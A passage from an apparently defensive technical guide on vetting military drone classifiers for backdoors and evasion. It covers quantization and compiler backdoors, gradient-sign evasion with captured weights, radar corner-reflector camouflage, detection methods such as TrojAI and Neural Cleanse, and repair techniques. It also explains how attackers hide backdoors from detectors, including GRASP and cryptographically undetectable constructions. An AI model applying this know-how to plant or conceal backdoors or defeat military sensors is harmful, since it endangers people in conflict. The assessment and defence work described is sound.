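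Rounding errors mostly cancel out in a network nobody has tampered with, but someone who controls the training can prevent this. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2021) describes networks that behaved normally at full precision but, after rounding, lost much of their accuracy, misclassified particular pictures or responded to a trigger, depending on how they had been trained. The attack in a single compromised model worked with several rounding methods, so changing the conversion tool isn't a reliable defence. Of the countermeasures tested, only retraining consistently removed the effect.

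Compilation can change a model's outputs without changing any of its weights. A compiler reorders calculations to make them faster, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In a network, these differences are normally far too small to change a label.

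Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a way to enlarge the differences that compilation introduces in a model's output. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, they built models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation but worked every time afterwards. They tested six models with three commercial compilers on two kinds of hardware, and normal accuracy didn't suffer. Unlike the ImpNet attack, theirs didn't require tampering with the compiler, so checking the compiler's signature wouldn't help. They also examined 100 popular models with no known attacks, and for 31 of them they found inputs that produced a different answer after compilation. They searched for those inputs deliberately, so the result is little guide to how often a drone would meet one by chance.

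These experiments used ordinary image and text models, and nobody appears to have repeated them with a military sensor. The assessor still has good reason to test the installed version, because compression can also do harm by accident. Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare the installed version with the full-precision model. Suppose the full-precision model gets 1,880 of 2,000 test images right and the installed version gets 1,870, a loss of half a percentage point. If the installed version gets 35 images wrong that the full-precision model got right, and 25 right that it got wrong, at least 60 answers have changed. If most of the 35 are tanks in snow, compression has damaged the classifier where it was already weak.

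The assessor should therefore compare the answers image by image and check every label that changed. On images without a trigger, this comparison reveals accidental damage but not a dormant backdoor. Any search for triggers has to cover the installed version too, but some methods need the weights or internal calculations, which a sealed chip may not provide. The contract should require the supplier to deliver a software copy that gives the same answers as the chip, and the assessor should confirm this on a few hundred images.

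### What an enemy gains from a captured drone

The checks described so far protect the model from alteration. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone could instead copy the model's weights, which would make evasion easier to plan.

Training uses the slope of the loss for each weight to make the loss smaller. An attacker with the weights can compute the slope for each pixel instead and change the picture to make the loss larger:

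*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇*ₓ*L),

where ∇*ₓ*L is the list of slopes for the pixels, "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, and ε limits how far any pixel may change. Repeating this in small steps usually gives a stronger result. Without the weights, the attacker can do the same calculation on a substitute model, and it will work to the extent that the real model has similar slopes.

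The synthetic-to-measured study by Peng and colleagues shows how much more effective attacks on its eleven victim networks become when the attacker has the real weights. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range. The table gives the results for one basic attack method when the attacker's model is ResNet-18, a common image network.

| What the attacker has | Share of images misclassified |
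|---|---|
| The victim's own weights | 99.63% |
| A substitute trained on the same measured images | 51.87% |
| A substitute trained on simulated images, then tuned for the attack | 47.36% |
| A substitute trained on simulated images | 24.97% |
| Random noise of similar strength | under 0.2% |

The first row is for a single network, while the others are averages over ten or eleven. With this method, an attacker who had captured the model succeeded about twice as often as one using the better substitutes. That advantage shrinks with better methods, the best of which raised the success rate in the second row to about 80%. Another substitute, using only simulated images, reached 58.34% after tuning. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

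Peng and colleagues trained the classifiers on all the available images and then attacked those same images, so the rates for new images may differ. The attacker working from simulated images had a simulated match for each radar image, showing the same vehicle from the same angle. In the field, the enemy would have to guess the angle. The attacks also changed pixels directly in software, but an enemy can't adjust individual pixels in an image that someone else's radar is forming.

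*SAIPAS* comes closer to what an enemy could do, because it restricts the attacker to placing metal corner reflectors on and around a vehicle, though the study is still a simulation. The attacker knows the classifier's weights and the radar's technical details but not the direction from which the radar will look. A computer search chose the position and tilt of four reflectors for each vehicle, each measuring 30 centimetres a side. On average, the classifier then misidentified 69.1% of the images it had previously got right. With randomly placed reflectors, the figure was 7.4%, so bright spots alone don't explain the effect.

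The attack's success rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight, but eight metal corners on and around a tank would be hard to mount and hide. The study also reports a 99.2% success rate with a single reflector when the attacker knows the angles exactly. That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers scored the attack on the same image they had designed it for. When the true angle could differ from the attacker's estimate by up to 45° in each direction, the rate with one reflector was 47.3%.

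The attack would probably work less well in practice than in the simulation. The simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, and it ignores the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector. It also assumes exact placement. Some of the computed positions might cover a hatch or a sight, and the crew would have to set up the reflectors again if the vehicle moved relative to its surroundings.

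Attackers didn't always need the weights either. Reflectors designed with one network fooled another, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the network they were designed on. MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool. An assessor of a radar classifier should therefore test evasion first with full knowledge of the weights, as the worst case, and then with a substitute network. If the two results are close, keeping the weights secret adds little protection and the money is better spent elsewhere.

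### What the weights reveal about the training images

The weights can also reveal information about the training images. A network tends to be more confident about images it trained on, so an enemy who has a photograph of a vehicle can sometimes tell whether the developer trained on it. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022) recovered recognisable training images from the weights of small networks with two classes. The drone's network is far larger and has five classes, so this result may not apply to it. The risk is probably greatest for classes with few pictures, because the network is most likely to have memorised individual images there.

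An enemy can also learn from the text in the files. Class names such as "T-72 with mine plough" reveal what the developer is looking for, and a leftover folder name can reveal where the pictures were taken. The developer should replace the class names with numbers in the installed version, delete comments and file paths, and keep the list of names on the operator's side if the design allows. If any training images are classified, the owner should treat the weights as classified too, until someone has shown that they leak nothing.

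### Encryption, tamper response and mixed fleets

There are three main ways to limit what an enemy gains from a captured drone.

| Protection | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the model file | Copying the weights from a storage chip | Reading them from memory while the drone runs |
| Tamper response, which erases the key or the model | Studying the drone after capture | A crash that disables the erasing circuit |
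| Different models across the fleet | Using one captured model against every drone | Evasion that works on several models |

The Atlantic Council report distinguishes data at rest, in motion and in processing. Encryption can protect the model while it is stored on the drone and while updates are being sent, but most chips have to decrypt the weights before they can calculate with them. Encryption also fails if the key is in ordinary storage beside the file. The key should be kept in a protected chip that software can't read directly, and the assessor should have a specialist try to extract the weights from a drone both while it is running and while it is switched off.

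Even if the weights are encrypted, an enemy who captures a working drone can test camouflage against it or use its outputs to build a copy of the model. The drone should therefore start only after its crew has authenticated itself, and it should limit what anyone can read from its connectors.

Tamper response destroys the key when somebody opens the casing or when the drone loses contact for too long, but a crash can cut the power that the erasing circuit needs. One solution is to load the key before each flight into memory that is erased when power is lost. However, a brief power failure in flight then also disables the classifier, and the crew has to handle keys in the field. Testing requires several expendable drones. Even if the key is erased in all of ten realistic crash tests, the results support only the claim that erasure fails less than about 26% of the time.

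A mixed fleet limits the damage if encryption and erasure fail. Suppose a quarter of the drones carry the captured model and the rest carry three different ones. With Peng and colleagues' rates for the basic attack, the evasive pattern would succeed against 99.63% of the images in that quarter and 51.87% elsewhere, or about 64% overall, compared with 99.63% if every drone carried the captured model. The better attack method would reduce this benefit, and each of the four models would need its own set of tests.

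It's also hard to know in advance which models differ enough to resist the same attack. In Peng and colleagues' results, an attack designed on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, fooled a Swin transformer every time, even though the two designs are quite different. The same attack fooled ResNet-18, another convolutional network, only 33% of the time. Before counting a mixed fleet as protection, the developer should test attacks designed on each model against all the others. Models trained on the same images will also tend to share shortcuts and poisoned examples, so a mixed fleet won't help much if the yellow panel is in the dataset.

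For a small drone that will sometimes land behind enemy lines, encryption with a key that is erased when power is lost is probably the best value, because it costs little and protects every copy. The unit should still assume that the enemy may have the weights from any lost drone, and it should keep a tested replacement model ready to install on the remaining drones.

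## Testing trained weights for hidden backdoors

A replacement model is only useful if it has no backdoor itself, and a valid signature can't settle that. An ordinary acceptance test can't either. Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one scene out of 10,000. The probability that 5,000 test images contain it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or 39%. Raising this to 95% would take about 30,000 images. Even if the trigger did appear, a classifier with 95% accuracy makes 250 errors on 5,000 images, and one more error on a tank with a yellow panel would attract no attention.

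If the enemy hides the panel until it is needed, none of the assessor's test images will contain it. Guessing the pattern is also hopeless, because a patch of six by six pixels, each black or white, has 2³⁶ possible versions, about 69 billion. An attacker can also train the network to ignore patterns that only resemble the trigger, as Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues did for the contest they describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023).

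Researchers examine the trained network for backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, and trigger inversion uses the network to compute a pattern that would work as a trigger. Both methods need access to the weights.

### Comparing the weights with reference models

For weight analysis, the tester gathers a set of reference models, some clean and some with planted backdoors. Software summarises the weights in each layer of each model with statistics such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread. The tester then trains an ordinary statistical classifier to use these statistics to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The method needs no images and takes little time once the reference models exist.

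Reese and colleagues describe one version that looks only at the final layer, where each class has its own row of weights. In most networks the features that enter this layer are never negative. If a trigger has to turn every kind of vehicle into a "civilian car", the car row must win whatever other features are present, so it accumulates large positive weights. Suppose the five rows of the drone's classifier add up to 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.4. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

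Q = (3.4 − 1.2) / (3.4 − 0.9) = 0.88.

With five values, a result above about 0.71 is unusual at the 95% level. But the rows vary naturally between architectures, so a threshold taken from clean reference models is safer. A trigger that affects only tanks may produce a weaker signal.

The order of the units inside a layer complicates the comparison, because swapping two units along with all their connections moves the weights without changing the network's answers. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes the effect of unit order. For networks trained from random weights, sorting raised the area under the curve (0.5 is no better than guessing) from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs.

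Sorting the weights destroyed useful information in networks that started from the same pre-trained weights. The area under the curve for one such group fell from 1.0 to 0.80. The drone's classifier started from a public backbone, so the tester should leave its weights in their original order and subtract the original backbone's weights to isolate the changes made by the developer's training. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the backbone.

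The spare capacity of a network like the drone's also makes weight analysis harder. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as models grew, although they warn that other differences between the models may have contributed.

Weight analysis also produces only a score. It doesn't reveal the trigger, so a developer who disputes the result has no trigger to examine, and the assessor can't test the classifier by painting the trigger on a tank.

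### Computing a trigger from the network

Trigger inversion can supply a candidate. The best-known method is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). Let *x* be a clean image, Δ a pattern of colours, and *m* a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) *x* + *m* Δ,

so the pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it alone where the mask is 0. For a chosen class *t*, the software looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

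[average over clean images of −ln *p*(*t* | *x*′)] + λ × [sum of all the values in *m*].

The average falls as the network labels more of the altered images *t*, and the sum falls as the mask shrinks. The number λ sets the balance between them. The software starts with a random mask and pattern and improves them in small steps, using the slope of the loss for each pixel. An attacker with a captured drone would use a similar method.

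It repeats the search for each class. Any classifier will answer "civilian car" if a picture of a car covers most of the image, so a clean network needs a large mask. A network with a backdoor for that class needs only something about the size of the trigger. Neural Cleanse therefore flags a class whose mask is abnormally small compared with the others. It measures how abnormal by

index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median),

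and treats a small mask with an index above 2 as suspicious.

Suppose the masks for the drone's five classes cover 2,900, 3,100, 2,700, 3,000 and, for "civilian car", 420 pixels. The median is 2,900 and the median distance from it is 200, so the index for "civilian car" is 2,480 / 297, or about 8. But five classes are too few for the index to be reliable. Masks of 2,900, 2,950, 3,000, 3,050 and 2,600 pixels would give the smallest an index of 4.7, even though it is only about 12% below the median. The tester should look at the sizes themselves and check how often the computed pattern works on images the search didn't use.

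The basic search also assumes that the trigger works on every class and stays in one place in the image. The yellow panel might affect only tanks, and its position in the image changes as the drone moves. To find a trigger that affects only one class, the software has to search each ordered pair of classes separately, which means a manageable 20 searches for five classes. K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI programme, spends most of its time on the pairs where the mask is shrinking fastest, and it cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier scanners. The software can account for changes in position by pasting the candidate pattern at different points on the vehicle during the search.

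Rounding to 8 bits also makes the search harder, because a tiny change before rounding usually has no effect afterwards, so the slope is zero. The tester can search a floating-point copy that contains the rounded weights, then test the results on the drone's chip.

According to Abbasi and colleagues, searches of this kind work well against patches that an attacker can reuse on many images, but work poorly when the trigger differs from image to image or the attacker edited the weights directly. Such a search should be fairly useful for the drone, because a crew needs a panel that works from many angles and distances and will therefore probably use a reusable patch. A determined attacker could still prepare for the search with GRASP, an attack described by Reese and colleagues. It shapes the network's response around the trigger so that following the slopes no longer leads to it, while the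 backdoor keeps working.

The computed pattern may not look much like the real trigger. In one part of the contest run by Mazeika and colleagues, teams received networks that all contained backdoors and had to find the trigger's position and shape. The winner's masks had an average overlap score of 28.4%, where 100% would be a perfect match, and Neural Cleanse scored 6.6%. Identifying the attacker's chosen class was much easier, with the winner right 98.6% of the time and Neural Cleanse 55.7%. An assessor who learns that "civilian car" is the suspicious class can search the training images with that label for the cause.

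### How TrojAI tested the detectors

IARPA's TrojAI programme aimed to produce software that detects backdoors quickly, accurately and robustly before a model is deployed, according to its web page, *TrojAI*. NIST prepared the tests with several partners. They trained 19,264 models during the programme, about half with backdoors, and divided the models into rounds by task.

In each round, the research teams received a training set of models and were told which ones had backdoors. NIST withheld a test set and usually a further holdout set. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on computers with no network connection. For each model, a detector had to output the probability that it contained a backdoor. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their software to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set was meant to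 expose this.

TrojAI aimed to produce automatic tools, so its teams could not examine the test models or try inputs by hand. The drone's assessor can do both and can also inspect the training data, which makes the assessor's task easier than theirs.

The image classification rounds used traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. A trigger could be a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, or a filter that changed the colours of the whole image. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. In the object detection rounds, a trigger could change an object's label, move its box, add a false box or delete a real one. Deletion matters for the drone because its classifier never receives the image of a tank that the detector has missed, so both models need testing.

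### Results by round

The table gives the best areas under the curve that Reese and colleagues report for each approach. They give no weight-analysis results for the first four rounds.

| Round | Task | Models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | Classification | 1,200 | 0.91 | – |
| 2, August 2020 | Classification | 1,392 | 0.91 | – |
| 3, December 2020 | Classification | 1,584 | 0.92 | – |
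| 4, February 2021 | Classification | 1,583 | 0.93 | – |
| 10, August 2022 | Object detection | 432 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, September 2022 | Classification | 720 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 13, February 2023 | Object detection | 486 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Trigger inversion gave similar results throughout, although scores varied widely between teams. In round 4, for example, the teams' areas under the curve ranged from 0.61 to 0.93.

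A weight-analysis method that looks for a straight-line separation between clean and backdoored weights scored 0.99 in round 11 but only 0.52 in round 13, about the same as guessing. Round 10 had used two architectures and a single image collection, while round 13 used three architectures and several collections, with only 121 models to learn from. Weight analysis seems to work when the tester has many reference models that closely resemble the suspect one, which a buyer seldom has.

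Scanners built for image classification also didn't transfer easily to object detection. On average they would have needed 50 hours for each model in round 10, where the limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN, a search designed for object detectors, finished in a few hundred seconds. It averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models from rounds 10 and 13, compared with 61% for the adapted scanners. A buyer with one drone model to check doesn't face a ten-minute limit and can let a slow search run for several days.

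Reese and colleagues published these figures in January 2026, but the newest models in the table date from February 2023. The programme's later detection rounds covered game-playing agents, malware, network traffic and language models. No round used radar, sonar or radio signals, and Reese and colleagues warn that detectors that work on one kind of data often fail on another.

### Detectors that recognise only what they have seen

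NIST also tested detectors from the second, third and fourth image rounds on models from the other two rounds. The detectors that did best in their own round often did badly in the others. One team's round 3 entry did well in that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4, although all three used similar pictures of traffic signs. Another team's later entries generalised better, so the weakness isn't inevitable. But a vendor who quotes a single score should have to say which models the detector was tested on.

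Some detectors had partly memorised their training models. Three successive entries from one team scored very well on those models and badly on the test and holdout sets. In the cases NIST examined, test results weren't noticeably better than holdout results, so the teams hadn't gained much from repeated submissions. NIST later found that the old detectors couldn't load the round 11 models because the training library had changed. A buyer who wants to recheck a drone after an update should keep a working copy of the detector's whole software environment.

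The contest run by Mazeika and colleagues shows how much detection depends on familiarity with the attack. They trained backdoored networks to resemble clean ones so that they would be harder to detect. The final round used networks built with one team's even more evasive method. The table gives the areas under the curve as percentages.

| Detector | Main detection round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
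| Winning team | 99.98 | 100 |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| MNTD, a trained detector | 63.4 | 49.8 |
| ABS, which stimulates individual units | 62.9 | 49.0 |

The main round's winner computed simple statistics for each layer and trained an ordinary statistical model on them. Mazeika and colleagues consider this good news for defenders because it suggests that it is difficult to hide a backdoor without leaving a mark on the weights. They are right about the networks they tested, but the teams had a training set of networks made with the same kind of attack. An assessor who doesn't know how an attacker worked has no such examples, and is in a position closer to that of the three existing detectors, two of which did no better than chance in the final round.

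### Why the drone would be a hard case

NIST examined which properties of a model made its backdoor hard to find, and the results are discouraging for a small classifier with a painted trigger. In round 11, detectors correctly judged 76% of the models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the others. The drone's classifier has five classes. Detectors were also more than 20 percentage points worse at identifying backdoored models when none of the triggers was a colour filter over the whole picture. A painted panel covers only part of the picture.

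The accuracy of some teams' detectors depended heavily on the model's architecture. One team's detectors correctly classified 95% of ResNet-50 models but only 67% of MobileNetV2 models, a compact design suited to a drone's chip. Another team's results for these two designs were almost equal. An assessor should therefore ask for results on the drone's own architecture instead of an average over several.

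In round 10, detectors caught about 67% of the models whose trigger changed an object's label, as the yellow panel does. Detectors were right 79% of the time when the trainers had varied the brightness and colour of their images, a common way to make a model more robust, and 95% of the time when they hadn't.

These percentages come only from detectors that had already passed a quality threshold, so a typical detector would do worse. They also rest on a few hundred models per round, though one round had about 900 million possible combinations of settings. According to the discussion of round 4, detection became harder as the trigger appeared in a larger share of the training images, but the list of conclusions for that round gives the opposite result.

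Evidence on whether weak backdoors, those with a low attack success rate, are harder to detect is just as mixed. NIST recorded how well each model performed on triggered images, which presumably reflects how reliably the trigger worked. In round 10, detectors correctly classified 88% of the models that scored high on this measure and 75% of those that scored low, so weak backdoors seemed harder to find. Round 13 showed the reverse, with 72% for high scores and 91% for low ones. The programme's separate study of weak backdoors used only language models. Weak backdoors remain a concern because an enemy might accept a trigger that works a third of the time if painting it costs nothing.

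Because published results transfer so poorly, the developer should measure the detector's performance on copies of the drone's own classifier. An engineer could train 40 clean copies and 40 with planted backdoors, using different panels, positions and numbers of poisoned images, and give them to the tester unlabeled. If the detector flags 2 of the 40 clean copies, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 17%. That interval is wide, but it applies to the drone's own classifier. Reese and colleagues put the training time for their simpler image models at 5 to 10 hours each on a powerful processor, so 80 copies might take 400 to 800 hours. That is a modest expense for a fleet, though perhaps not for a handful of drones.

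### Triggers that nobody planted

A search may find a small, effective pattern in a network that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans and trace them to shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. They were common in round 2, where the trainers hadn't hardened the networks against evasion, and they caused many false alarms.

Natural weaknesses in clean models also make it hard to set a threshold for a positive result. In object detection, a computed patch could succeed more than half the time on a clean model, while patches computed for real backdoors often succeeded only 50–70% of the time. A weak backdoor can therefore look the same as a natural weakness.

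Ex-Ray, another method from the programme, tries to distinguish backdoors from natural patterns by checking whether a pattern imitates a normal difference between classes. Suppose a search finds a pattern that makes the classifier label tanks as civilian cars. The software finds the smallest set of internal units whose values, when exchanged between pictures of tanks and cars, also exchange the labels. It then finds the units through which the pattern changes the label. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern is probably natural and resembles a real feature of cars, such as a windscreen. If they hardly overlap, the pattern works through units unrelated to the features of cars, which suggests a backdoor. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

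TrojAI's clean models were probably easier to recognize as clean than a real drone's classifier would be. Its test team selected models for high accuracy because a network that often confuses two classes is hard to distinguish from one with a backdoor. If a drone's clean classifier regularly mistakes civilian trucks for military ones, a small pattern may be enough to switch its label from one to the other, and a scanner may raise a false alarm.

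The developer can narrow down the cause by trying the computed pattern on a copy of the model retrained from random weights on the same images, and on a classifier trained on images from another source. The interpretations in the table are inferences from how backdoors arise.

| Retrained on the same images | Trained on other images | Most likely source of the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern works | Pattern works | A natural similarity between the classes |
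| Pattern works | Pattern fails | The training images, through poisoning or a shortcut |
| Pattern fails | Pattern fails | The downloaded backbone, tampering with the weights, or a quirk of this one model |

A pattern's failure on a second network is weaker evidence than its success, because a pattern computed on one network often works less well on another even when both have the same weakness. Testing the pattern on several retrained copies makes the comparison more reliable.

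### What a positive result is worth

Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but the share among real military classifiers is unknown and presumably far smaller. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

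90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

If half of the models had backdoors, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.90/0.05, or 18, whatever the prior odds. If intelligence about the backbone's publisher had already raised the probability of a backdoor to 10%, a flag would raise it to 67%. The threat model therefore affects how to interpret the detector's result as well as which tests to order.

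A model that passes may still have a backdoor. In the example, ten backdoored models pass along with 94,905 clean ones, so the probability of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. That reduction is useful only if the detector catches 90% of the backdoors that this particular attacker might use.

The assumed detector is also better than most of those in the TrojAI rounds. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models with a 5% false-alarm rate has an area under the curve of about 0.98. The best result in round 13 was 0.93, which corresponds to catching about 67% at the same false-alarm rate.

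A second detector helps less than it would if its errors were independent of the first one's, because a natural weakness can set off both. With independent errors, two flags would raise the probability of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to 24%. It is better to follow up a flag with a different kind of evidence, such as training images that contain the computed pattern, or a flight past a real panel with a grey one for comparison.

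### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are computationally undetectable, meaning that no test that runs in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has proved that they are, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

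"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier and that a tester can't detect just by submitting inputs and reading the answers. The attacker adds a calculation that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if it does. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, so a tester who found an input that activates the backdoor would in effect have forged one, which is supposed to be infeasible. Seeing one triggered input doesn't help to make another. But a tester who can examine the network's internal structure could find the extra calculation, so the proof is mainly an argument against buying a model that the buyer can't inspect.

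Their other construction is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple types of model. One of these passes the input through a layer of random numbers that training never changes, and learns only how to combine the results. The attacker trains this model normally on unaltered data, but uses a secret to choose the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, provided that a problem related to those behind some modern encryption methods is hard to solve. Someone who knows the secret can change the model's answer by slightly altering an input.

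The proof doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone can hide one this way in a deep image network like the drone's. The networks in the TrojAI and contest results contained more ordinary backdoors, and detectors found many of them. The triggers in the proofs are precise changes to the numbers that enter the model. A tank crew would have to produce those changes with paint, and they would have to survive haze, camera movement and resizing. The signature in particular probably would not survive. An intruder with access to the drone's video stream could introduce the triggers more easily.

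The proof rules out a general test that could take any finished model from an untrusted supplier and certify that it has no backdoor. It does not rule out controlling how the model is trained. An attack that relies on specially chosen random numbers fails if the developer has to take them from a source that nobody on the project can influence, such as a lottery draw held after everyone has agreed on the data and settings. A second engineer can then repeat the training and compare the results. For the drone, this would cover the whole network only if the developer trained it from scratch instead of using the downloaded backbone.

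## Repairing or restricting a suspect model

Since no general test can prove a model clean, an assessor will sometimes have to decide what to do with a suspect one. Suppose a trigger search finds a small pattern that makes the drone's classifier label tanks as civilian cars. The unit can reject the model and fly without it, have the developer retrain it on vetted data, have someone repair the weights, or field the model under restrictions.

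For a classifier as small as the drone's, retraining is usually best. One training run takes hours, so most of the work is vetting the images and repeating the tests. Retraining doesn't help if the poisoned images are still in the dataset or if the backdoor is in the architecture. Repair suits a buyer who can't retrain, typically because the supplier keeps the training data. If the unit doubts the supplier as well as the file, it should reject the model, because the next version would come from the same people.

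### How repairs work

Fine-tuning means training the suspect model a little longer on clean, correctly labelled pictures. This may achieve little. In the simplified tank example, clean pictures leave the weight on the panel unchanged. In a real network, the panel's rule shares weights with everything else, so fine-tuning does change it, but only slightly, because the network already classifies the clean pictures well and the slopes of the loss are therefore close to zero.

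Pruning removes the units that stay idle on clean pictures, because a unit that responds only to the trigger, such as a yellow panel, would be among them. The developer then fine-tunes the network to recover the lost accuracy. This method fails if the trigger activates units that ordinary pictures also activate. It can also remove useful units, since a unit that is idle on pictures of sand may help the network recognise tanks in snow.

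Distillation trains a new network to copy the suspect network's answers on clean pictures. None of these pictures contains the panel, so the answers reveal little about it. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, TrojAI programme manager Kristopher Reese calls distillation into a smaller model a "pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers.

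In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) proposed making the network forget its task before retraining it. The developer first trains it on a few clean pictures with randomly chosen wrong labels until it can no longer do its job. Training on correct labels then restores the ordinary task but not the rule for the panel, because the clean pictures contain no examples of that rule. Recovery is quick because the forgetting step mainly changes the layers near the output, where the network turns features into labels, and the early layers keep most of what they learned.

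The table shows how well the methods worked on CIFAR-10 against a backdoor that attaches a small trigger-recognising network to the main one. The score is the accuracy after repair minus the remaining attack success rate, all divided by the accuracy before repair.

| Clean pictures, as a share of the training set | Selective Amnesia | Attention distillation | Further training only |
|---|---|---|---|
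| 10% | 96.2% | 81.2% | 40.1% |
| 1% | 89.0% | 56.4% | – |
| 0.1% | 85.0% | 18.6% | – |

Attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model and uses it to teach the original. It needs far more clean pictures than Selective Amnesia does. Zhu and colleagues developed Selective Amnesia themselves, but they tested it on thousands of models, including some from TrojAI. A clean-label attack resisted it better than the other attacks did, still working on up to 10% of triggered pictures after repair.

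Selective Amnesia doesn't suit every classifier. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) adapts it for a task with only two classes, because a randomly chosen wrong label is then always the same one. Selective Amnesia also requires a model that can be fine-tuned, which rules out some older classifiers still used for signals.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) repairs the final layer. When a network is trained for long enough, this layer's rows of weights, one for each class, tend towards equal length and even spacing, a pattern called neural collapse. With *K* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two rows approaches −1/(*K* − 1), so for the drone's five classes the angle approaches about 104°. Backdoors disturb this symmetry. On photographs in 100 classes, poisoning 1% of the training data nearly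 doubled the unevenness in row length, and poisoning 5% increased it about sixfold.

The repair replaces the final layer with a perfectly symmetrical one, freezes it and retrains the other layers on a small clean set. This set needn't come from the original training data, which is useful when a supplier withholds that data. Unevenness in the final layer does not by itself indicate a backdoor, since a clean traffic-sign network had more uneven rows than any of the poisoned networks in the 100-class test.

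### Measuring a repair

TrojAI scored repairs by their fidelity. If *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the accuracies on clean pictures, then

fidelity = [(*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *S*₀] × (*A*₁ / *A*₀).

Zhu and colleagues also call their score "fidelity", but it can differ widely from TrojAI's. Suppose a repair halves a weak backdoor's success rate from 40% to 20% and lowers accuracy from 94% to 91%. TrojAI's formula gives 0.5 × 0.968, or 0.48, while Zhu and colleagues' gives (0.91 − 0.20) / 0.94, or 0.76. An assessor given a fidelity score should also ask for the backdoor's success rate and the model's accuracy before and after the repair.

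Reese and colleagues report these results from TrojAI's image round:

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The second and third methods do not change the weights. Extra software compares the network's internal values for each incoming picture with those for 300 clean reference pictures, then either rejects the picture or replaces the values. The text accompanying these results gives 0.94 for the last method instead of 0.97. Both methods were trained on 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them with backdoors, so they may do worse against an unfamiliar attack. In a related test, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the attack success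 rate from 18% to 29%.

Reese and colleagues call Selective Amnesia and the neural-collapse repair promising, but their chapter on mitigation gives no scores for either.

The fidelity formula is also hard to use in practice, because only someone who knows the trigger can measure *S*₀ and *S*₁. TrojAI's evaluators knew the trigger because they had planted it. The drone's assessor can try the repair on copies of the classifier with planted backdoors, such as those trained to test the detector. The assessor can also test the suspect model with the computed pattern. If that pattern fails in all of 299 independent trials, its success rate is probably below 1%, but a different trigger might still work every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

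Repair also produces a new model, so the engineer has to convert it again and the assessor has to repeat the tests, including those for each slice. If the clean set contains no snow, the repair may remove the network's ability to classify images with snow in them. Zhu and colleagues sensibly suggest that buyers use their own test images for the repair, but those images can't then be used for the acceptance test.

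### Repairing without detecting

If detectors are unreliable, it might make sense to repair every model without first searching it for backdoors. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue for this by comparing it to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none. They prove that such repair can work even against backdoors that no practical test could find.

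Their method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* (wrapping round at *n*, as a clock does at 12) but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute

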